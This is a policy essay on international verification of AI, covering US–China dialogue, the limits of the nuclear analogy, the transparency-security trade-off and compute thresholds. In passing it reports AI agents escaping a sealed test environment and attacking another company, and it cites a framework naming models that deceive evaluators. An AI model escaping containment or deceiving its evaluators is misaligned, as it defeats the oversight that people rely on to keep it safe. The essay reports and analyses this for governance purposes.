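Illinois's SB 315, signed in 2026, introduces audits starting in 2028. The delay gives auditors and companies time to prepare, somewhat as the NPT gave its parties time to conclude their safeguards agreements. But two years is a long time in AI, and the models auditors examine may be quite different from those legislators had in mind.

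China also regulates AI developers, but mainly those that offer a service to the public on the mainland. Zhao explains that these developers may have to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and that regulators can examine their training data and algorithms. A separate Chinese safety framework mentions models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding and gives no independent evaluator a legal right to remain inside a laboratory.

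These laws let governments supervise companies, which is easier than verifying what another government does. The EU can fine a developer that hides a commercial model, but it has no authority over a secret project run by the American or Chinese military. Domestic regulators could still help with a later treaty, as Euratom's inspectors helped the IAEA.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

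Only the commitments between the United States and China involve the two countries that an AI treaty would most need to restrain. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese official He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue had been set up. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Bessent thought the next meeting might be in two months. Bessent had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work.

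The presidents met in Washington later that week. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. That deadline is only for holding talks, and neither government announced any consequence for missing it.

It was still unclear in early December whether the exchange had taken place. In November, Bessent described much of the work as still to come. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him as saying that the two countries "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. They were also still establishing the channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

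Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November Bessent described a new understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This covers far more decisions than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

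The US-China commitment to human control became broader but no easier to verify. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the commitment did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough. A commander who approves every recommendation from an AI system within a few seconds might meet the wording of the commitment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, officers under wartime pressure could come to depend on the AI system.

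Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had opposed regulation, but notes that the White House gave no details of their content, their timetable or how the two countries would apply them.

An earlier agreement between the two countries shows how vague wording can fail. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* observes that neither government trusts the other to judge intent. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar problem because it also bans an activity based on its purpose. ChinaTalk recommends starting the dialogue with one or two subjects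 on which progress is likely, perhaps in a working group.

Some people think the dialogue should not try to produce binding limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this would treat the talks as an arms control negotiation. Exchanges of information are easier to start and might prevent a crisis, but they create no obligation that an inspector could later verify. In the nuclear case, a binding obligation gave the IAEA its access.

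| Commitment | Deadline | Who checks | Duty to negotiate checks | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPT safeguards article, 1968 | Eighteen months from the start of talks for most states | IAEA | Yes | Every five years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Nobody | None | About every five years |
| EU duties on general-purpose AI | Two weeks to report a model above the threshold | European Commission | Not needed, because the law gives powers to inspect | 2029, then every four years |
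| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | A meeting by November | Nobody named | None announced | None announced |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 | None announced | Nobody named | None announced | None announced |

The American and Chinese governments could add some of the missing features without agreeing on a limit. The Center for American Progress wants them to set up a working group that would meet on a fixed date, where each side would explain how it uses tests and restrictions to slow frontier development. It also wants them to define the kind of security threat that would make them slow down further. Requiring them to bring a draft verification plan to that meeting would bring the arrangement closer to the NPT's safeguards article.

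Naming an inspector would be harder without an agency like the IAEA. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that neither Washington nor Beijing yet has institutions that combine technical testing of AI models with authority over national security. Each would have to build that capacity before its officials could judge what the other side showed them.

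## Objections to using the nuclear case as a model for AI

People who want the dialogue between Washington and Beijing to produce inspections often point to the NPT. The comparison is also common in academic work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some of the sharpest criticism of the comparison comes from nuclear specialists.

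### How much nuclear governance achieved

In *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2026), Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche argue that admirers of the nuclear order give it too much credit. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today, and many people take this as proof that the nonproliferation treaty and its inspectors worked.

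Panda and LaRoche give other reasons for the low number of nuclear-armed states. American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan, cost helped stop Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. The world also came close to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, when a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace during the crisis, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

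Most of this is fair, and American records on South Korea and Taiwan support it, but one example is weaker. Panda and LaRoche say that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, but much of the secret enrichment work that inspectors missed came later, and it took a war and unusually intrusive inspections to end the programme.

The best reply to the objection that the NPT did not stop determined states is that the case for committing before monitoring is possible only requires the treaty to have produced inspections that governments would not otherwise have accepted. The growth of the IAEA's budget and access after 1970 is decent evidence that it did. The near misses of 1962 involved countries that already had nuclear weapons, and NPT inspections were never meant to restrain those countries.

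An AI agreement that worked as well as the NPT would probably still fail to stop a few determined governments. The world has so far survived having nine nuclear powers, but stopping most governments would not be enough if one secret AI project could do irreversible harm.

Panda still sees some value in the nuclear experience. Writing with James McKeon, Panda urges AI researchers to prepare the technical work on verification now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely.

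### A model is both the design and the material

Inspectors can count and track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI. Panda and LaRoche also stress that people can copy, transfer and adapt models, according to Digi24's summary in *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes a related point about openly released models. Nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a government can close a reactor or dismantle centrifuges.

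Nuclear secrets can be copied too. The NPT's negotiators had no way to check whether a nuclear power had given another country a weapon design. They could tolerate this because a design is useless without fissile material. Model weights, by contrast, need only enough chips to run them. Three H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could comfortably hold the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example. Even MIRI's very strict draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

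Supporters of an agreement reply that governments should act earlier, while a developer is still training the model on thousands of chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats computing power as the nearest equivalent of plutonium, but doubts that governments can deny it to others as effectively as they deny plutonium. Acting earlier would help with models that nobody has trained yet, but it does nothing about models already on people's computers, so any agreement would have to accept those as its starting point.

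### Private companies and the missing disaster

Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, but private companies lead the development of AI and have commercial reasons to move faster than regulators. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares the chief executives of these companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas AI executives answer to investors. AI companies also make money by distributing their models widely, while nuclear-armed states work hard to prevent others from getting their weapons.

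Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. Daalder replies, in effect, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments can choose whether to allow private control of AI. They do not let companies own nuclear weapons, and they put civilian nuclear power under an elaborate international regime.

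The nuclear inspection system also had to accommodate companies. West German and Japanese worries about trade secrets helped determine where IAEA inspectors may go. But governments supervised nuclear industries closely from the start, whereas most are now trying to regulate AI companies that are already large. A government that signs an agreement limiting AI would need domestic law to make its companies comply. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

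Panda and LaRoche's other worry is that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Incidents like this alarmed officials in Washington, but they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage. Panda and LaRoche doubt that such incidents can sustain the political pressure a lasting oversight system would need.

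Governments did not sign the NPT until 23 years after Hiroshima, so the bombing did not lead quickly to controls. Iraq had never built a bomb, but its secret programme still led to stronger inspections, partly because an inspectorate already existed. A serious AI scare could have a similar effect if some kind of agreement were already in place. Panda and LaRoche themselves say that the world cannot wait for a disaster.

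### Enough access to reassure a rival, but not to help it attack

Agreements to build fewer weapons are rare, even though they could save both sides in an arms race money. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* adds that monitoring can expose other military capabilities or targets.

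Coe and Vaynman's theory is a game between two states. They compare what happens with and without an agreement, and ask when neither state would do better by breaking it. In the main version, only one state can arm. In the online appendix, they extend the game to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows the conflict. Let t be the probability that monitoring catches a cheat. A state gains 30 if it cheats successfully and loses 20 if it is caught. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

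20t ≥ 30(1 − t), so t ≥ 0.6

The agreement also saves the state 25 in weapons spending, but more monitoring exposes more of its weaknesses. Suppose this exposure costs 50t. The state will accept the agreement only if:

50t ≤ 25, so t ≤ 0.5

No level of monitoring satisfies both conditions, so the states keep arming. If a better instrument halved the harm from exposure to 25t, the state could accept any level of monitoring, and any level of 0.6 or higher would deter cheating. This would not help if the two states had no savings to share.

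Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* uses two variables to explain why the conflict between detecting violations and limiting what inspectors see is worse for some technologies. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, a rival needs more intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect a violation. The second, integration, is how deeply the technology is built into military organisations and the civilian economy. Inspectors who examine a deeply integrated technology see a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement.

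Missiles in fixed silos do well on both variables, because a silo has no civilian use and satellites can photograph it. Biotechnology does badly on both, which helps explain why the biological weapons ban still has no inspectors. Uranium enrichment is arguably in between. An enrichment plant can produce material for reactors or bombs, but few other industries depend on it, so an inspection reveals little about the rest of the economy.

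AI looks closer to biotechnology on both variables. Daley places large AI training clusters between missiles and biotechnology because they are big, use a lot of power and depend on a concentrated supply chain. But a cluster's size does not show what it is computing or for whom. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI, a general-purpose technology, like weapons that governments can count and cap.

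Chemical weapons are an important counterexample. Civilian chemical plants are widespread and some can make weapon ingredients, yet governments accepted international inspections of them in 1992. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate. For AI, an article in Lawfare expresses hope that privacy-preserving computation would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing their own secrets.

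### Counting silos before visiting factories

The treaties on American and Soviet missiles developed much as Coe and Vaynman's theory would suggest. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Silos are large, do not move and take a long time to build, so satellites could count them without inspectors entering either country. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

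The agreement set limits only on what satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add many more. The 1963 test ban had left a similar gap by allowing underground testing to continue.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring missiles on trucks, which can move or be hidden in a shed. The 1987 INF Treaty, which covered many of these missiles, was the first missile treaty between the superpowers to allow inspectors. Under that treaty and then START I, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for about two decades, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on monitoring AI computers, argues that such checks let the two countries keep a treaty without trusting each other.

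Inspectors arrived at the factory gates fifteen years after the agreement on silos, and better equipment does not fully explain the change. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and was willing to accept inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had treated as spying. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. If so, the conflict between transparency and security is severe but can change, though nobody can plan when such a leader will come to power.

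The last treaty in this series, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are trying to upgrade their forces and deploy more strategic weapons.

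The limits on nuclear arms lapsed even though satellites can count silos better now than in 1972. This is a problem for the claim that verification technology makes agreements possible, and equally for the expectation that a first agreement will lead steadily to stronger ones.

### What monitoring data would reveal about AI

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's problem to a specific agreement between the United States and China. Both countries must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers, and must allow the run to be monitored. The agreement does not limit what either country may build, because its purpose is to prevent surprises.

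National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records they could not secretly alter. A technical office under joint control would receive limited reports, compare them with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

Even these limited reports could reveal a lot. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps caused by broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine them with satellite images, hiring and power use to estimate when a new model will be ready. A rival could also store the data and study them later with better AI. As analysis improves, the same report gives more assurance about compliance but also exposes more secrets.

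The number of reports affects how much they reveal, as does their content. An office that receives one yes-or-no answer a month about a whole country gets 12 answers a year. If it instead receives one a day from each of 50 data centres, it gets 18,250 a year and may be able to work out when each large project began and ended.

Daley therefore asks for what he calls filterability, which means that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other information. The inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore secrets. Designers would have to test how much the system leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines its answers with other data. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it a conjecture that a whole system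 could withstand a hostile government.

The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory showed inspectors only a missile's diameter, which suggests that limiting what inspectors can see is a reasonable engineering goal. But the scanner measured one property of one object, whereas AI monitoring would produce continuous records that analysts can combine. Rules about the official records also cannot stop an intelligence agency from drawing its own conclusions from other sources.

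Daley also wants joint tests before governments settle into fixed positions. He points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas for a complete nuclear test ban before governments used them in the 1996 treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing.

### A limit that loses its meaning

Governments took almost three years after signing the NPT to write its model inspection agreement, and nearly 29 years to approve the Additional Protocol. The amount of plutonium in a bomb did not shrink much during that time, but AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, a trend called algorithmic efficiency.

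If the efficiency gain is g-fold each year, the computation needed after t years is:

Operations needed = original operations ÷ g^t

An ability that takes 10^25 training operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years if efficiency tripled each year, or 2.8 × 10^23 if it rose sixfold each year. MIRI would ban training above 10^24 operations. The table assumes H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, as in the earlier examples.

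| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time until the need falls to 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^24 | 89 days | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 32 days | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 8 days | 1.3 years |

Estimates of the actual rate of algorithmic progress vary. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This equals an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold in January 2025. A sixfold annual gain is therefore a pessimistic assumption for anyone trying to enforce a limit, but not an absurd one.

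Baker suggests lowering the threshold as efficiency improves, so that it keeps covering dangerous training runs. An agreement could make this easy by putting the threshold in an annex that a council can change. But a lower threshold is harder to enforce because smaller runs need fewer chips. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s. A run of 2.8 × 10^23 operations in the same time takes about 90, far fewer than the thousands of chips targeted for monitoring in the RAND working paper.

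Some models can also improve without a new training run, because they give better answers when they use more computation on each question. Daley accepts that training compute will not be a good measure forever, but defends it as a useful warning sign for the near term.

The pace of AI progress is a strong argument against copying the NPT's slow procedures. It is a weaker argument for delaying an agreement, because the training runs that matter need fewer chips every year and become harder to detect. A limit on the largest runs could also restrain the most advanced developers for a while, even as older capabilities become cheap to reproduce. How long that would last depends on how quickly smaller developers catch up, and restricting large experiments might also slow the search for better methods.

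### Why the country in the lead might refuse

By the time the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, each could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the other. Sam Winter-Levy, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, describes this second-strike capability as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. If a country had 1,000 warheads and an attack destroyed 95 per cent of them, it would still have 50, enough to ruin dozens of cities. A moderate lead in missiles therefore gave little advantage, and either country could give one up without losing much.

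Advanced AI may not work this way. A country might expect its lead to grow until no rival could catch up, for instance because its AI would help build better AI. Daley concedes that the leader would then lose by giving its rival advance warning. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises the possibility that a lead in AI could even undo the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons created.

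The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the country leading in AI should not accept any limits. It claims that China wants AI arms control because China is behind and intends to cheat, while American companies would mostly obey the law. Kluth reads China's position differently and thinks a country slightly behind cannot slow down without losing.

Whether the leading country or the one behind has more reason to refuse a limit on AI probably depends on the limit. A ceiling on the size of training runs lets the country behind catch up, so the leader has more to lose. A freeze on the number of chips preserves the leader's advantage, so the other country has more reason to refuse. The Soviet Union refused a similar arrangement in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The United States offered to give up its weapons once international controls were working, but the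 Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme first.

The institute's fear of cheating is well founded for a promise without verification, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. It is a weaker objection to an agreement with strong inspections, since the inspections would exist largely because neither side trusted the other.

The country ahead in AI might still accept limits if it doubted that its lead would last, and Daley thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither country can be sure of staying ahead. It might also accept limits if it feared its own technology. Kluth borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. If a powerful AI could escape its makers' control, both countries would be in danger whoever built it first. That shared danger could serve the same purpose as mutual vulnerability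 did in the Cold War, but only if the countries' leaders believed in it. Nuclear explosions had left little doubt about what a bomb could do, whereas experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. Daley likewise says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Verification can make an agreement safer for an undecided government, but a government convinced it is about to win has little reason to sign.
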